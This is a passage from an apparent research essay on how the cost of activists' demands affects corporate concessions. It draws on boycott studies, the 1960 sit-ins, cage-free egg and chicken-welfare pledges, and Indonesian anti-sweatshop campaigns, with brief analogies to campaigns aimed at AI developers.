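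Boycott research has concentrated on harm to the target company. King (2008), in *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, used newspaper reports of boycotts of American companies from 1990 to 2005 to study which companies conceded. Companies were more likely to concede if the boycott drew a lot of press coverage, especially if their reputation had already suffered or their sales had been falling. *Social Protest and Corporate Change* (2016), which compares combinations of conditions across corporate campaigns of the 1990s and early 2000s, similarly stresses how visible the company's brand is and how much influence third parties have.

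King found that companies with falling sales were more likely to concede, which is evidence against the idea that companies concede when they can afford to. Barko and colleagues found the same pattern in private engagements. A company whose sales growth was one standard deviation lower was about 10 percentage points more likely to agree to a request, and companies holding a lot of cash were less likely to agree to environmental requests. A struggling company probably has more to fear from offended customers or investors. If this holds for AI, developers with fast-growing revenue would be hard to persuade even when a demand would cost them little, although probably few companies in either sample grew as fast as these developers have.

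Another problem is that the outcome measure covers very different concessions. According to King's *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (2011), past studies found that at least a quarter of prominent boycotts win some kind of concession. In 2001 Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition asked Toyota to withdraw an advertisement that Jackson said reinforced racial stereotypes. Toyota withdrew it and also announced a 35% increase in its spending on minority businesses, which was more expensive than what the coalition had asked for. In 1990 a Christian group boycotted Burger King for sponsoring television programmes it considered immoral. After two months the company bought newspaper advertisements defending its commitment to traditional values on television.

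McDonnell and King use the term "prosocial claims" for statements in which a company advertises its good conduct without acknowledging the campaign or accepting its complaint. Counting these claims as partial wins will understate how much the cost of a demand reduces a campaign's chance of success, because companies facing expensive demands have the most reason to offer something cheap instead.

### What the missing campaigns do to the numbers

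Campaigners who avoid expensive demands they expect to lose weaken the correlation between cost and success, as in the models above, even if researchers measure cost accurately. Researchers can correct for selective targeting with a standard method named after the economist James Heckman. They first estimate how likely each company was to become a target, then use that estimate to adjust the analysis of success. Barko and colleagues did this and found no sign that the fund's choice of companies had distorted their results. But the correction covers only which companies the fund approached, not what it asked of each one. If the fund saved reorganisation requests for companies that seemed open to them, the true effect of asking for reorganisation is larger than 16 points.

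The correction works best when some factor affects whether campaigners target a company but not whether the company gives in. Such factors are rare, because campaigners usually choose companies partly by how likely they are to give in.

### Lunch counters in 334 cities

Studies of the 1960 sit-ins avoid some of these problems because researchers can count the cities where nobody protested. *Protest Campaigns and Movement Success* (Biggs and Andrews, 2015) covers 334 Southern cities. Between 1 February and 14 April 1960, black students and their supporters sat in at segregated businesses in 66 of them. The outcome was whether at least one lunch counter in a city had desegregated by the end of 1961. This had happened in 90 of the cities, according to lists from the Congress of Racial Equality, a civil rights group.

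Of the 66 cities with early sit-ins, 41 desegregated a lunch counter (62%), compared with 49 of the other 268 (18%). After adjusting for local civil rights organisations, politics and the economy, Biggs and Andrews estimated that a sit-in multiplied the odds of desegregation by about five. That would raise a 20% chance of desegregation to about 55%. The estimate barely changed when they compared cities only with others in the same state.

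More than half of the cities that desegregated had no sit-ins during those ten weeks. Some had protests later, and in others the owners may have acted to prevent them.

The study does not estimate what desegregation would have cost a shop, but some of its local measures bear on the owners' fears. Luders argued that merchants expected white customers to boycott them if they gave in. In counties with an organised white supremacist group, the odds of desegregation by the end of 1960 were about five-sixths lower. In counties where 98% of voters had backed strict segregationists for governor, the odds were about three-quarters lower than where 58% had. Both results could reflect a high cost of conceding. They could also reflect shops being willing to desegregate but unable to, as in Albany, Georgia, where the city commission blocked businesses that tried.

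The effect of neighbouring cities is better evidence about cost. Between mid-August and mid-September 1960, a city as close to desegregated cities as Covington, Kentucky, desegregated at about four times the rate of one as isolated from them as Tallahassee, Florida. Competition cannot explain much of this, since few people would drive to another city for lunch. Biggs and Andrews suggest that owners heard that shops nearby had desegregated with little economic harm. If so, the actual cost may not have changed, but owners had learned roughly how large it was, which made it closer to a bounded cost.

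Competition within a city did matter. The managers of Woolworth's and Kress in Austin would not desegregate unless locally owned shops joined them, because they feared being singled out as "Yankee Merchants". In Nashville, six stores desegregated their counters at the same time, with no advance publicity. Formal committees of local businesses usually arranged such matched concessions.

### How much harm protest does

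Estimates of the harm campaigns do are easier to find than estimates of what concessions cost, because share prices are public. In a 2007 study of protests against American companies, King and the sociologist Sarah Soule estimated that a protest lowered the target's share price by 0.4% to 1.0%. For a company worth $10 billion, that is $40 million to $100 million. If investors discount future costs at 8% a year, that loss equals a permanent cost of $3.2 million to $8 million a year. On these figures, a company could justify a modest recurring expense to avoid an average protest, but not one that threatens the business.

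Some campaigns harm companies more than the average campaign does. *Do Social Movements Improve Corporate Behaviors?* (Soule, 2021) reports that sales fell 4.7% after the anti-sweatshop campaigns of the 1990s, and that the clothing company Fruit of the Loom lost $50 million in sales during a 2009 boycott over its closure of a factory in Honduras. Lost profit is smaller than lost sales. If the company kept ten cents of each dollar of sales as profit, it would have lost about $5 million in profit.

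In his 2011 study King examined what makes a boycott harmful. The first fall in the share price depended more on which company was targeted than on the strength of the campaign. Demonstrations and celebrity endorsements had no measurable effect on the price at the start, but they brought press coverage, and continued coverage pushed the price down further. Larger companies were more vulnerable to both press coverage and falls in share price, while companies with spare resources were better protected against the falls. The Midas Project began with a small AI company because it expected large ones to take more resources to beat. King's result on size complicates that reasoning, because a large company may need more pressure but also gives journalists more reason to write about the campaign.

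The newest study of campaigns by non-governmental organisations covers far more campaigns, but it does not record whether companies met the campaigners' demands. Selmani Herab (2025), in *The Role of Non-Governmental Organisations in Corporate Governance*, examined over 30,000 campaigns against American companies from 2011 to 2023. Targeted companies were more likely to force out their chief executives and paid their executives less. Their shareholders also filed more resolutions and voted against management more often. These findings are provisional because the paper is an unfinished draft, with notes to the author in place of some results.

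If the findings hold, campaigns harm both the company and the people who make its decisions. The rule Johnston described treats the company as a single actor that weighs its own losses. But an executive who stands to lose a job or a bonus may agree to a concession that costs shareholders more than the campaign would have. An executive may also refuse a concession that would cost shareholders less than the campaign, if conceding would damage the executive's own standing and refusing would hurt only the shareholders.

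### A costly response to a cheap demand

*The Real Effects of Environmental Activist Investing* (Naaraayanan, Sachdeva and Sharma, 2026) comes closest to measuring what a concession costs. It studies the Boardroom Accountability Project, which New York City's pension funds launched in November 2014. The funds filed proposals asking companies to let long-term shareholders nominate directors, a right called proxy access. The funds targeted 62 companies over climate change and others over executive pay or the make-up of the board. A company could grant proxy access by amending its bylaws, and nearly 90% of all the targets eventually did.

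The companies that the funds had targeted over climate change also cut their plants' releases of toxic chemicals, relative to sales, by about 15% compared with similar companies in the same industry. They changed equipment and working practices and spent more on pollution control, while production stayed about the same. Operating expenses rose by about 21%, and profitability fell by 3.3 percentage points, from a base of about 5.1%. Companies that the funds had targeted over pay or board diversity did not cut their pollution, which suggests that the companies targeted over climate change were responding to the subject of the campaign and not just to the attention.

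This was an expensive response to a demand that cost almost nothing on paper. The most likely reason is that the demand put directors' seats at risk. Proxy access would let shareholders nominate rivals to sitting directors, and the campaign's backers included three of the four largest American pension funds. Directors therefore had a personal reason to spend shareholders' money on cleaner plants.

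The funds' method of picking climate targets also reduces the selection problem. They used a published list of the coal, oil and gas companies with the largest reserves, so they were not simply choosing companies that seemed ready to yield. A statistical check confirmed that being on the list and being large predicted selection, while other financial features did not.

The cost estimates need more caution than the pollution estimates because the campaign began as oil prices were collapsing, when companies with large fossil fuel reserves would have lost more than others in the same broad industry. Matching companies on size, profitability and industry may not remove this difference, so the campaign may not have caused all of the fall in profitability. The study also cannot show whether cost predicts success, because nearly every target agreed to the formal demand.

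The companies' shares did worse after investors learned of the proposals, and Naaraayanan and colleagues interpret this as investors expecting the changes to cost more than they were worth. King and Soule had interpreted similar falls as harm from protest. Share prices alone cannot show which interpretation is right, because a company's price should fall by the concession cost if investors are sure it will give in, however large the threat, and by the harm from protest if they are sure it will refuse. An average across many protests mixes the two.

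### A study that could settle the question

A campaign group could separate the effect of a demand's cost from other influences on success by running a randomized experiment. It would prepare a cheap and an expensive version of the same demand for several hundred similar companies. Before anyone contacted the companies, an independent accountant would estimate what each version would cost each of them, including the worst case. The group would then assign the versions at random, so that stubborn and willing companies were equally likely to receive the expensive one, and spend the same staff time on every company until a fixed deadline. It would count private agreements as well as public ones, and check two years later whether the companies had done what they promised.

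The number of companies needed depends on the size of the effect. If the expensive version won 52% of the time and the cheap one 68%, the same 16-point gap that Barko and colleagues found after adjustment, the group would need about 145 companies for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If companies watch one another, as the shop owners of 1960 did, a win at one would influence the next, so the group would have to assign whole industries at random, which would take even more companies.

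Campaigners would have good reason to refuse the experiment, since they would have to press some companies for things they did not expect to get. It is also impossible for frontier AI developers, because there are only a handful of them. A shareholder fund could take a more modest step by adding to the records it already keeps. Each time it opened a case, it could note an estimate of what the request would cost the company, and it could do the same for requests it considered and dropped.

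## What cage-free eggs and slower-growing chickens cost food companies

Few campaign records include an estimate of what a demand would have cost the company. Eggs are an exception, because economists have itemised the costs of keeping hens with and without cages, and some large buyers publish how many eggs they use. Many of the same groups also asked companies to switch to slower-growing chickens. That switch raises a farmer's costs by a percentage similar to that of going cage-free, but some of the companies that promised it sell little except chicken.

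### One farm with three kinds of henhouse

*Effects of housing system on the costs of commercial egg production* (Matthews and Sumner, 2015) gives the most detailed cost accounts. It followed two flocks at an American commercial egg farm. The farm divided each flock among three houses on the same site. One house had conventional cages, which held six hens each and gave a hen less floor space than a sheet of printer paper. Another had larger "enriched" cages with perches, a nesting area and a scratch pad. The third was an aviary, a cage-free house where hens can move around. The farm used one breed of hen and one accounting system throughout, so differences in bookkeeping or local prices cannot explain the gaps in cost.

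| Cost per dozen eggs (US cents) | Conventional cages | Enriched cages | Cage-free aviary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed | 42.5 | 41.7 | 43.6 |
| Young hens | 14.8 | 14.3 | 22.1 |
| Labour | 1.9 | 5.6 | 7.4 |
| Energy and miscellaneous | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| All operating costs | 61.2 | 63.6 | 75.1 |
| Buildings, equipment and land | 5.8 | 12.0 | 16.2 |
| Total | 67.0 | 75.6 | 91.3 |

Operating costs were 23% higher in the aviary than in the conventional house. Total costs were 36% higher, a difference of 24 cents a dozen, or about 2 cents an egg.

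Feed is the largest cost in every house but accounts for only about 1 cent of the difference. Capital accounts for 10 cents, because the aviary cost about $39 per hen to build and equip, against $15 for the conventional house at the same year's prices. Pullets (young hens) account for another 7 cents. The farm had to rear the aviary's pullets in an aviary so that they would get used to one, which raised the price of each bird from $4.48 to $6.33. More of them also died during the laying period (13.3%, against 4.8% in the conventional house), so the average bird laid fewer eggs. The remaining 5 or 6 cents are labour, since workers in an aviary have to pick up eggs laid on the floor and remove dead or dying hens from the flock.

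The conventional house held almost 200,000 hens and the aviary only 50,000, which weakens the comparison. A manager's time costs four times as much per hen in the smaller house, and the building probably costs more per hen too. The enriched house allows a rough correction, because it was about as small as the aviary and the farm built both in 2011. The aviary's eggs cost 16 cents a dozen more than the enriched house's. If size explained the whole gap between the two caged houses, 16 cents would also be the premium over a conventional house as small as the aviary. But hens in enriched cages also had more space, which costs money at any scale, so the true premium is probably between 16 and 24 cents.

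Matthews and Sumner also assumed a rate of 10% a year for interest and depreciation. In their other scenario, which uses 5%, the premium falls to 19 cents, or 30%. The farm had never run an aviary before, and WATTAgNet, a poultry trade publication, reports that researchers on the same project thought inexperience might explain some of the deaths. But experience would not save much on pullets. If the aviary hens had laid as many eggs per bird as the conventional ones, the pullet cost would have fallen only from 22 cents a dozen to 21, because most of the extra cost comes from the higher price of each bird.

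Part of the funding came from an industry group, the Coalition for a Sustainable Egg Supply. *Inside McDonald's Bold Decision to Go Cage-Free* (Kowitt, 2016) reports that McDonald's and its egg supplier Cargill were founding members, and that animal welfare groups dismissed the coalition's research as flawed because the industry had an interest in keeping cages. Any such bias would make cage-free eggs look more expensive, so it does not threaten the conclusion that they cost only a little more. McDonald's had therefore helped to pay for a measurement of the premium six months before it made its pledge. Johnston thought food companies could work out the most they would have to pay, and McDonald's, one of the largest, did so.

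### Later estimates and the price on the shelf

Industry and advocates now give fairly similar figures. Caputo, Lusk and colleagues surveyed American egg producers for a report published in February 2023. Producers expected cage-free costs to be at least 8% to 19% higher, depending on the type of expense, and revenue to be only 8% higher. Videnova (2026), a trade analyst, puts the extra cost of inputs at 20% or more in *US egg producers squeezed between cheap eggs and costly corn*. Wisner (2025) writes in *Egg Cost Myths We Are No Longer Buying*, for the advocacy group The Humane League, that cage-free eggs cost 19 cents a dozen more to produce, or 25%. Costs have risen since the farm study. Ibarburu (2026) estimates in *U.S. conventional egg cost of production and prices* that a dozen caged eggs cost about 79 cents to produce in April 2026. A premium of 20% to 36% would add 16 to 28 cents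 a dozen, still around 2 cents an egg.

Shoppers often pay a much larger premium. In mid-July 2026, according to the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), supermarkets advertised conventional eggs at an average of $1.02 a dozen and cage-free eggs at $2.65. The difference of $1.63 is six to ten times the extra cost of production. But the USDA's *Egg Markets Overview* of September 2025 lists cage-free eggs on promotion at $2.73, 14 cents less than conventional ones. Production costs cannot have changed enough in ten months to explain the swing.

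Judging the cost of a cage-free pledge by shelf prices would overestimate it several times over. Bollard, who then ran Open Philanthropy's farm animal programme, proposed an explanation in *Will Companies Make Good on Cage-Free Pledges?* (2019). Grocers sell ordinary eggs at little or no profit to bring people into the shop, and charge more for cage-free eggs because the shoppers who want them are willing to pay. Wisner's example from Target fits this account. In Michigan, which bans the sale of eggs from caged hens, the chain charged $2.99 for a carton that cost $4.69 in Chicago.

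### What the pledge cost McDonald's

What matters to a company is how much a more expensive ingredient adds to its total spending, which depends on how much of the ingredient it buys. As a share of sales,

extra cost = price premium × (spending on the ingredient ÷ sales)

In September 2015, McDonald's announced that its restaurants in the United States and Canada would use only cage-free eggs within ten years (McDonald's 2015). It was buying about two billion eggs a year for its American restaurants and 120 million for its Canadian ones. At an extra 2 cents an egg, the American part of the pledge would cost about $40 million a year once complete.

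At the farm's cost for caged eggs, 67 cents a dozen, two billion eggs cost about $112 million. Hudson and Lusk, in their paper on activists' threats, put McDonald's annual sales at about $40 billion, so the eggs equal 0.28% of sales. A 36% premium for cage-free eggs adds 0.1% of sales. The sales figure is older than the pledge, but the chain's own customer count also implies a small cost. McDonald's served more than 25 million people a day in the United States, or about nine billion a year, so the switch cost less than half a cent per customer.

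This was still about four times the $10.5 million a year that Hudson and Lusk estimated for the hen standards McDonald's had adopted after PETA's campaign. The company made both concessions, and both cost a tiny fraction of its sales.

McDonald's could have made a smaller concession by switching to enriched cages. Eggs from these cost 9 cents a dozen more than eggs from conventional cages, which would have added about $14 million a year. The coalition's research, which also covered worker health and hen deaths, favoured enriched cages in several respects. Kowitt reports that McDonald's rejected them because customers didn't know what an enriched cage was. It therefore accepted a further $26 million a year to go cage-free, a change that people would recognise. In Baron and Diermeier's terms, the extra spending earned a larger reward. Sales were slumping at the time, and Steve Easterbrook,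 the chief executive, saw better ingredients as part of the recovery. The net cost of the pledge may therefore have been well under $40 million, or even negative. The sales figures can't show whether it was, because the company introduced all-day breakfast within weeks of the announcement.

### Who pays

In 2016 McDonald's said it would absorb some of the cost of switching to cage-free eggs, and its executives said they would not raise prices. Much of the cost could still fall on the independent owners who run nearly 90% of its American restaurants and have to buy the eggs. A cost of $40 million, divided equally among 14,000 restaurants, comes to about $2,900 each.

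Farmers face much larger costs. An egg producers' group cited by Kowitt estimated that a cage-free house costs two to three times as much to build as a caged one. The Department of Agriculture's Craig Morris put the cost of converting the industry at about $7 billion, roughly as much as its annual retail sales. Greg Herbruck, a Michigan farmer who supplies McDonald's, expected to remodel 26 houses and rebuild five more. Another supplier, Forsman Farms, spent millions on a cage-free site in Minnesota, according to the Minnesota Star Tribune's *McDonald’s eggs are now 100% cage-free with assist from Cargill* (2024). Kowitt wrote in 2016 that other egg buyers had given no sign that they would help pay.

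A farmer can recover this spending if the buyer signs a long contract at a price that covers it. In interviews, producers told Caputo and colleagues that they struggled to get loans without such contracts, partly because banks would no longer accept caged houses as collateral. The researchers also modelled a 20-percentage-point rise in the market share of cage-free eggs, with no change in demand. If production costs were 20% higher, producers would lose $72.5 million a year in profit, before paying for any new buildings.

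In 2026 farmers seem to be losing money on the switch to cage-free eggs. Videnova reports that wholesale prices for these eggs have regularly been at least 25 cents below their usual level relative to caged eggs. Some producers have packed them as ordinary eggs to recover a little of their value. Some farmers have not been receiving the premium that shoppers pay in stores. These are spot prices, however, and farmers with long contracts may be doing better.

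This division of the cost makes a pledge easier to win, because the campaigner needs a promise only from the buyer, who pays little. The egg producers, who face the large bill, have promised nothing, and if they do not switch to cage-free production, the buyer may not have the eggs to fulfil the pledge. The estimates of $7 billion and 0.1% of sales describe the same reform, so a researcher would have to identify whose decision the campaign needed before judging which estimate predicted the outcome.

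### How many companies kept their word

McDonald's (2024) announced in February 2024 that its American restaurants were using only cage-free eggs, two years ahead of its pledged deadline. Faunalytics, a research library for animal advocates, summarised a review of restaurant chains in *2025 Cage-Free Deadline Looms For U.S. Restaurants*. The review, which relied on the companies' own public reports, found that nine drive-through companies, including Starbucks and Shake Shack, already bought only cage-free eggs and that another thirteen reported progress.

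Grocers have been slower to switch, and Bollard cites an estimate that retailers bought 81% of the eggs covered by pledges. In 2019 the cage-free share at the four largest grocers ranged from 12% to 29%. Costco's share had risen from 26% in 2015, when advocates campaigned hard against the company, to 89%.

The 2-cent premium is a poor measure of what the pledge costs a grocer. A grocer that keeps its pledge has to take the cheapest carton off the shelf, whereas a restaurant customer ordering a breakfast sandwich never sees a cheaper egg next to it. In the survey by Caputo and colleagues, 55% of consumers chose eggs mainly on price and did not care how the hens lived. If shops removed conventional eggs and left other prices unchanged, the share of people buying no eggs would rise by 20 percentage points. A grocer that does this alone also risks losing customers, and the rest of their weekly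 shopping, to a rival that still sells eggs for a dollar. That loss is much harder to estimate than a premium per egg. A state law removes most of the risk by binding every shop at once, much as a matched concession would.

As early as 2019, Bollard noted that Marriott and Burger King had postponed pledges due in 2015 and 2017, and that Disney and Hilton had only partly fulfilled theirs. He cited a review by Karolina Sarek of the charity incubator Charity Entrepreneurship, who expected just under half of companies to carry out new animal welfare pledges. The Humane League campaigned against Marriott and Hilton over the missed deadlines and won broader pledges with tighter timetables. Campaigners therefore had to spend more money on concessions they had already won, and the companies had to decide again, after the deadline, whether to comply.

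Even so, the cage-free share of the national laying flock grew from 12.7% (37.3 million hens) in 2015 to 45.3% (136.6 million) on 1 September 2025, according to the Department of Agriculture. The number of cage-free hens had reached 148.8 million by the start of July 2026 (USDA 2026), and Videnova gives an average of 150.7 million for August, a record and almost 48% of the flock. The producers whom Caputo and colleagues surveyed were a little too optimistic in expecting 51% by January 2026.

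Two adjustments make the record less impressive as evidence for pledges. Bird flu killed 36.3 million laying hens in the first nine months of 2025, and farmers replaced the cage-free ones faster than the caged ones. If the caged flock had stayed at its January size, the cage-free share in September would have been about 43%. State laws also did much of the work. Poultry Times lists ten states that require cage-free eggs, and Bollard estimated in 2019 that the laws in four of them would require about 46 million more cage-free hens. The cage-free flock has grown by about 84 million since he wrote, so those laws could account for around half of the growth. (Some of the companies with pledges sell eggs in those states, and campaigners pushed for many of the laws, so it is hard to credit each hen to one cause.)

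By Bollard's count, the American cage-free pledges made between 2015 and 2017 covered more than 240 million hens, and most had a deadline of 2025. Not all of the country's cage-free hens lay for companies with pledges, but even if they did, the pledges would now be less than two-thirds fulfilled.

A shortage of cage-free eggs no longer explains why some pledges remain unfulfilled. Paul Shapiro of the Humane Society of the United States told Kowitt that McDonald's had turned him down for years because there weren't nearly enough of the eggs. Its two billion eggs a year would take roughly seven million hens, about a fifth of all the cage-free hens in the country in 2015, and other buyers had already claimed many of those. McDonald's got its eggs by promising to buy them years ahead. According to analysts Videnova cites, by 2026 farmers responding to laws and pledges had built too much cage-free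 capacity. Whether the remaining pledges are met now depends largely on which eggs retailers choose to buy and how they price them.

### A similar premium on a much bigger ingredient

The Better Chicken Commitment covers chickens raised for meat. Companies that sign it, or the identical European Chicken Commitment, promise that all the fresh, frozen and processed chicken they sell will meet its standards by 2026. Farmers must keep no more than 30 kilograms of live bird per square metre (European law allows up to 42) and provide natural light, perches and things to peck at. They must also use breeds that grow more slowly and have fewer health problems. The commitment includes rules on slaughter, and auditors check compliance.

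The largest cost estimate comes from *Costs and implications of the European Chicken Commitment in the EU* (Gittins, Douglas and Townsend, 2024), a report that the European poultry processors' association, AVEC, commissioned from the consultancy ADAS. It estimates that the standards raise the farm cost of a kilogram of chicken meat by 37.5%, from €2.02 to €2.77, but the cost of a live bird by only 21.9%, from €2.74 to €3.34.

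The two percentages differ because slower-growing birds carry less meat for their weight. Gittins and colleagues assume that breast, leg and wing meat makes up 56% of a standard bird's weight but 50% of a slower-growing one's. Spreading a 22% higher cost over 11% less meat gives an increase of about 37%. That figure depends heavily on the assumed difference in yield. In 2019 the same consultancy expected the carcass yield to fall by only about one percentage point.

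Other researchers have found smaller increases. Faunalytics' *The Impact Of The European Chicken Commitment* summarises an independent study of six European countries, with 2024 as its base year. Costs rose by 18.5% on the farm, 16% after slaughter and 19% after workers had cut the birds into consumer products. Slaughter and cutting add costs whichever bird a farmer raises, which dilutes the percentage increase. The ADAS estimate leaves those stages out and divides only the farm's costs by the weight of meat. Gittins and colleagues also list earlier estimates, including 18% from their own consultancy's British study, about 23% for Dutch farms under a similar standard, and 17% per kilogram of live bird in the Netherlands, from a report published by the campaigning federation Eurogroup for Animals. The independent study's results are much closer to the advocates' figure than to the processors'.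 For a company that buys prepared chicken, the 19% figure is the most relevant starting point.

The premium for slower-growing chicken is 19% by one estimate and 37.5% by another, compared with 20% to 36% for cage-free eggs. Based on these percentages alone, the two demands would seem about equally hard for companies to meet. The table applies the formula used for McDonald's to two hypothetical chains, one with a few chicken dishes on the menu and one that sells mostly chicken.

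| Company and ingredient | Ingredient as a share of sales | Premium | Extra cost as a share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| McDonald's, eggs | 0.28% | 36% | 0.1% |
| Mixed menu, chicken (invented) | 5% | 19% | 0.95% |
| Chicken specialist (invented) | 20% | 19% | 3.8% |
| Chicken specialist, ADAS estimate (invented) | 20% | 37.5% | 7.5% |

Relative to sales, the specialist's extra cost is at least 38 times what McDonald's paid for eggs. If the specialist keeps 10% of its sales as profit, the extra cost would take more than a third of that profit, even at the lower estimate. It could instead raise the price of a £10 meal by 38p, a small increase, but it might then lose customers to a rival that had made no such promise.

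Farmers and processors would also need new buildings for slower-growing chickens. Gittins and colleagues expect a square metre of chicken house to produce 44% less meat a year, so they calculate that maintaining the European Union's output would take 9,692 more houses, costing €8.24 billion. They assume that every farm in the union converts and that people eat as much chicken as before, so their estimate is for a much larger change than a few hundred companies have promised.

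Companies signed the chicken pledge even though it was the costlier demand. Signing several years before the 2026 deadline cost them almost nothing and brought immediate praise, so the pledge looks like a success if judged only by signatures. A company can likewise adopt an AI safety framework with a pause condition at almost no cost and get the praise immediately. Cost should therefore predict whether companies follow through better than it predicts whether they sign, and the chicken pledge has now reached the date when signatories had to start paying.

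### Eight restaurant groups leave together

In February 2026, eight British hospitality businesses with 18 brands between them withdrew from the Better Chicken Commitment and joined a new industry body, the Sustainable Chicken Forum. The trade magazine Poultry World names KFC, Nando's, Burger King, Popeyes, Wingstop and Wagamama among the brands. The forum promises to measure welfare outcomes, develop common reporting and fund research, but it does not require members to change breeds.

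The companies gave the switch to slower-growing breeds as their main reason for leaving the Better Chicken Commitment. FarmingUK's *Fast-growing breed row erupts after firms quit Better Chicken Commitment* sets out their case. Slower-growing birds make up only about 5% of British chicken production, too few to supply national chains. Industry estimates suggest that they eat around 10% more feed and drink much more water, which raises greenhouse gas emissions. Several of the companies have public net zero targets. Allen Simpson, chief executive of the trade body UKHospitality, said that demand for chicken was rising sharply and operators had to maintain a steady supply, but that members remained committed to improving welfare.

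Compassion in World Farming, one of the groups behind the commitment, called the withdrawal "deeply disappointing". It argued that more space and natural light do little for birds that grow so fast they develop leg disorders and heart problems. Chicken that met the full standard was already on sale in Britain, and retailers such as Marks & Spencer were expanding their ranges. The group said it had offered companies later deadlines, and it called claims that slower-growing breeds would harm food safety or the environment "unfounded".

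The evidence on emissions goes against the campaigners, though by less than the industry's figures suggest. The independent study found that greenhouse gas emissions per kilogram rose by 6% on the farm and by 11% after processing, because slower-growing birds need more feed for the same weight. Gittins and colleagues put the rise at 24.4%. The independent researchers also found 37% more phosphorus in the birds' waste per kilogram of meat. They left out ammonia, which they thought might be two to three times higher. The campaigners have the better case on food safety. Dutch records suggest the switch could cut antibiotic use by as much as 85%, and 96% of slower-growing flocks received no antibiotics in 2024, compared with 77% of fast-growing ones.

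A 6% to 11% rise in emissions would make a company's net zero target harder to meet. But selling 11% more of its current chicken would add at least as much, and its trade body reports sharply rising demand. It is therefore doubtful that emissions alone would have led these companies to leave.

### Cost, supply and safety in numbers

Breed supply is the most concrete of the stated reasons. Slower-growing birds were 5% of production, so a large chain could not have switched immediately. Cage-free hens were also scarce in the United States in the year that McDonald's made its pledge, at 12.7% of the flock. Their supply grew because buyers committed to a date and farmers believed them. British farmers have no reason to raise slower-growing birds until a restaurant group agrees to pay for them, so the companies partly caused the shortage by delaying their orders.

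The companies' response to the offer of later deadlines is more informative. If supply had been the only obstacle, extra years would have removed it, and the companies could have accepted the offer and stayed on the pledge. Instead, they dropped the breed requirement altogether. More time would not eliminate the higher cost per kilogram or the higher emissions, so one or both probably mattered as well.

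Companies seem to have adopted the cheaper parts of the pledge and dropped the most expensive one, the change of breed. This also points to cost as the reason. Itemized figures from Gittins and colleagues allow a rough split of the extra 60 cents per bird between breed and space. Feed and chicks account for 34 cents, almost entirely because of the change of breed. Keeping fewer birds in a house raises the building cost per bird by about 6 cents, and the longer growing period adds another 7. Even if lower density caused all of the remaining increase, breed would account for about two-thirds of the total. Breed also accounts for all of the loss in meat. On those figures, extra space alone would raise the cost of a kilogram of meat by at most about 7%, compared with 37.5% for the full package. Compassion in World Farming says the food service sector has already made progress on several of the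 requirements other than breed.

Even so, cost, supply and emissions are hard to separate, because all three depend on the fact that a slower-growing bird eats more and takes longer to reach its weight. Comparing the companies is another way to test the role of cost. If cost as a share of sales determined which companies left, the chicken specialists should have left and the chains with mixed menus should have stayed. KFC, Nando's, Popeyes and Wingstop fit that prediction, but Burger King and Wagamama also left, and they sell a good deal besides chicken. A full test would also need the signatories that remained, sorted by how much chicken they sell.

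The chains with less to lose may have left because leaving together was safer. A single chain that abandoned a welfare pledge would have been an obvious target, and campaigners could have put all their staff on it. Eight groups leaving at once divide that attention, and each can cite the others and a respectable-sounding forum as evidence that it is being reasonable. This is a matched concession in reverse, since campaign harm falls for every company that joins the exit, while a chain that stays behind pays more for its chicken than the rivals that left. Both effects could lead a company to leave even if it could have borne the costs of staying. In Luders's terms, such firms look like conformers.

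Diners may also give companies less credit for slower-growing chickens than for cage-free eggs. "Cage-free" is short enough to print on a menu. McDonald's turned down enriched cages because customers did not know what they were, and a slower-growing breed may mean as little to them. If so, companies got less in return for the more expensive change.

A rule that applied to every company would remove much of the difficulty. In January 2026, a month before the British withdrawals, Norway committed to ending the use of fast-growing breeds. Chains that buy Norwegian chicken will not have to choose between keeping a welfare promise and matching competitors' prices, though their customers will probably pay more for chicken.

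## What anti-sweatshop campaigns cost clothing makers

A restaurant chain that promises cage-free eggs has to buy them, but clothing brands mostly buy from factories they do not own. A brand's promise of better pay therefore raises a contractor's costs first, and the brand may or may not cover the increase. When journalists reported abuses at Nike's Asian suppliers in the early 1990s, Nike answered that the workers were the contractors' responsibility, according to teaching material from MIT OpenCourseWare. Critics were not satisfied, and Nike later adopted a code of conduct and hired staff to check on its suppliers. The best evidence of what such campaigns cost the factories comes from Indonesia.

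### Two kinds of pressure on Indonesian factories

In the 1990s the United States threatened to withdraw Indonesia's tariff privileges over labour abuses, and the Indonesian government responded by raising the minimum wage, which roughly doubled in real value. Meanwhile, activists attacked Nike, Reebok and Adidas over conditions in the Indonesian factories that made their shoes. *Moving Up or Moving Out?* (Harrison and Scorse, 2004) tried to separate the effects of these two pressures. It used the government's compulsory survey of manufacturers with more than 20 employees to compare 1990 with 1996, stopping before the 1997 currency crisis.

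Harrison and Scorse first counted a plant as targeted if it made textiles, footwear or clothing and either exported or had foreign owners throughout the period. This included many plants that activists had never heard of. A later version, *Improving the Conditions of Workers?* (Harrison and Scorse 2005), narrowed the group to plants in the districts where the brands' suppliers had attracted media attention.

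At 1996 prices, the average Indonesian clothing or shoe plant that exported paid an unskilled worker $623 a year in 1990 and $886 in 1996, a rise of $263. Exporters in other industries raised pay by only $81, from $824 to $905. The difference of $182 is a first estimate of how much the campaigns raised annual pay. Clothing and shoe plants that sold only within Indonesia, which activists ignored, raised pay no faster than similar plants in other industries.

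Targeted plants paid less to begin with, so a rising minimum wage would have pushed up their pay faster even without activists. Harrison and Scorse therefore adjusted for how far each plant's 1990 wage fell short of the 1996 minimum. The average gap was about 50%, and plants closed roughly half of it, which gave unskilled workers a real raise of about 25%. Wages at targeted plants rose by a further 9% to 25%, depending on the method. Skilled workers, who already earned well above the minimum, got no such extra raise, so a general boom in shoes and clothing is unlikely to explain it.

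Harrison and Scorse also modelled the factory's choice, in much the same way as Baron and Diermeier modelled a company's. In simplified form, a factory pays the minimum wage M instead of a lower wage w if

G/L > M − w

where G is the penalty it expects for paying less and L is its number of workers. The legal fine in the mid-1990s was about $50. For a plant with 400 workers, that is 12.5 cents each even if inspectors were certain to catch it, and in 1995 fewer than 40% of Indonesian-owned plants paid an average wage above the minimum. Activists raised G for exporters, which could lose a famous customer.

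The wage data fit this account. When Harrison and Scorse allowed the effect of the minimum wage to differ for targeted exporters, they found that these plants had closed the whole gap between their wages and the legal minimum, and that this explained all of their extra wage growth. The activists in effect enforced a law that the government did not. The factories conceded money they already owed, so the results cannot show whether the same pressure would have won a living wage above the legal minimum.

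### Jobs, profits and closures

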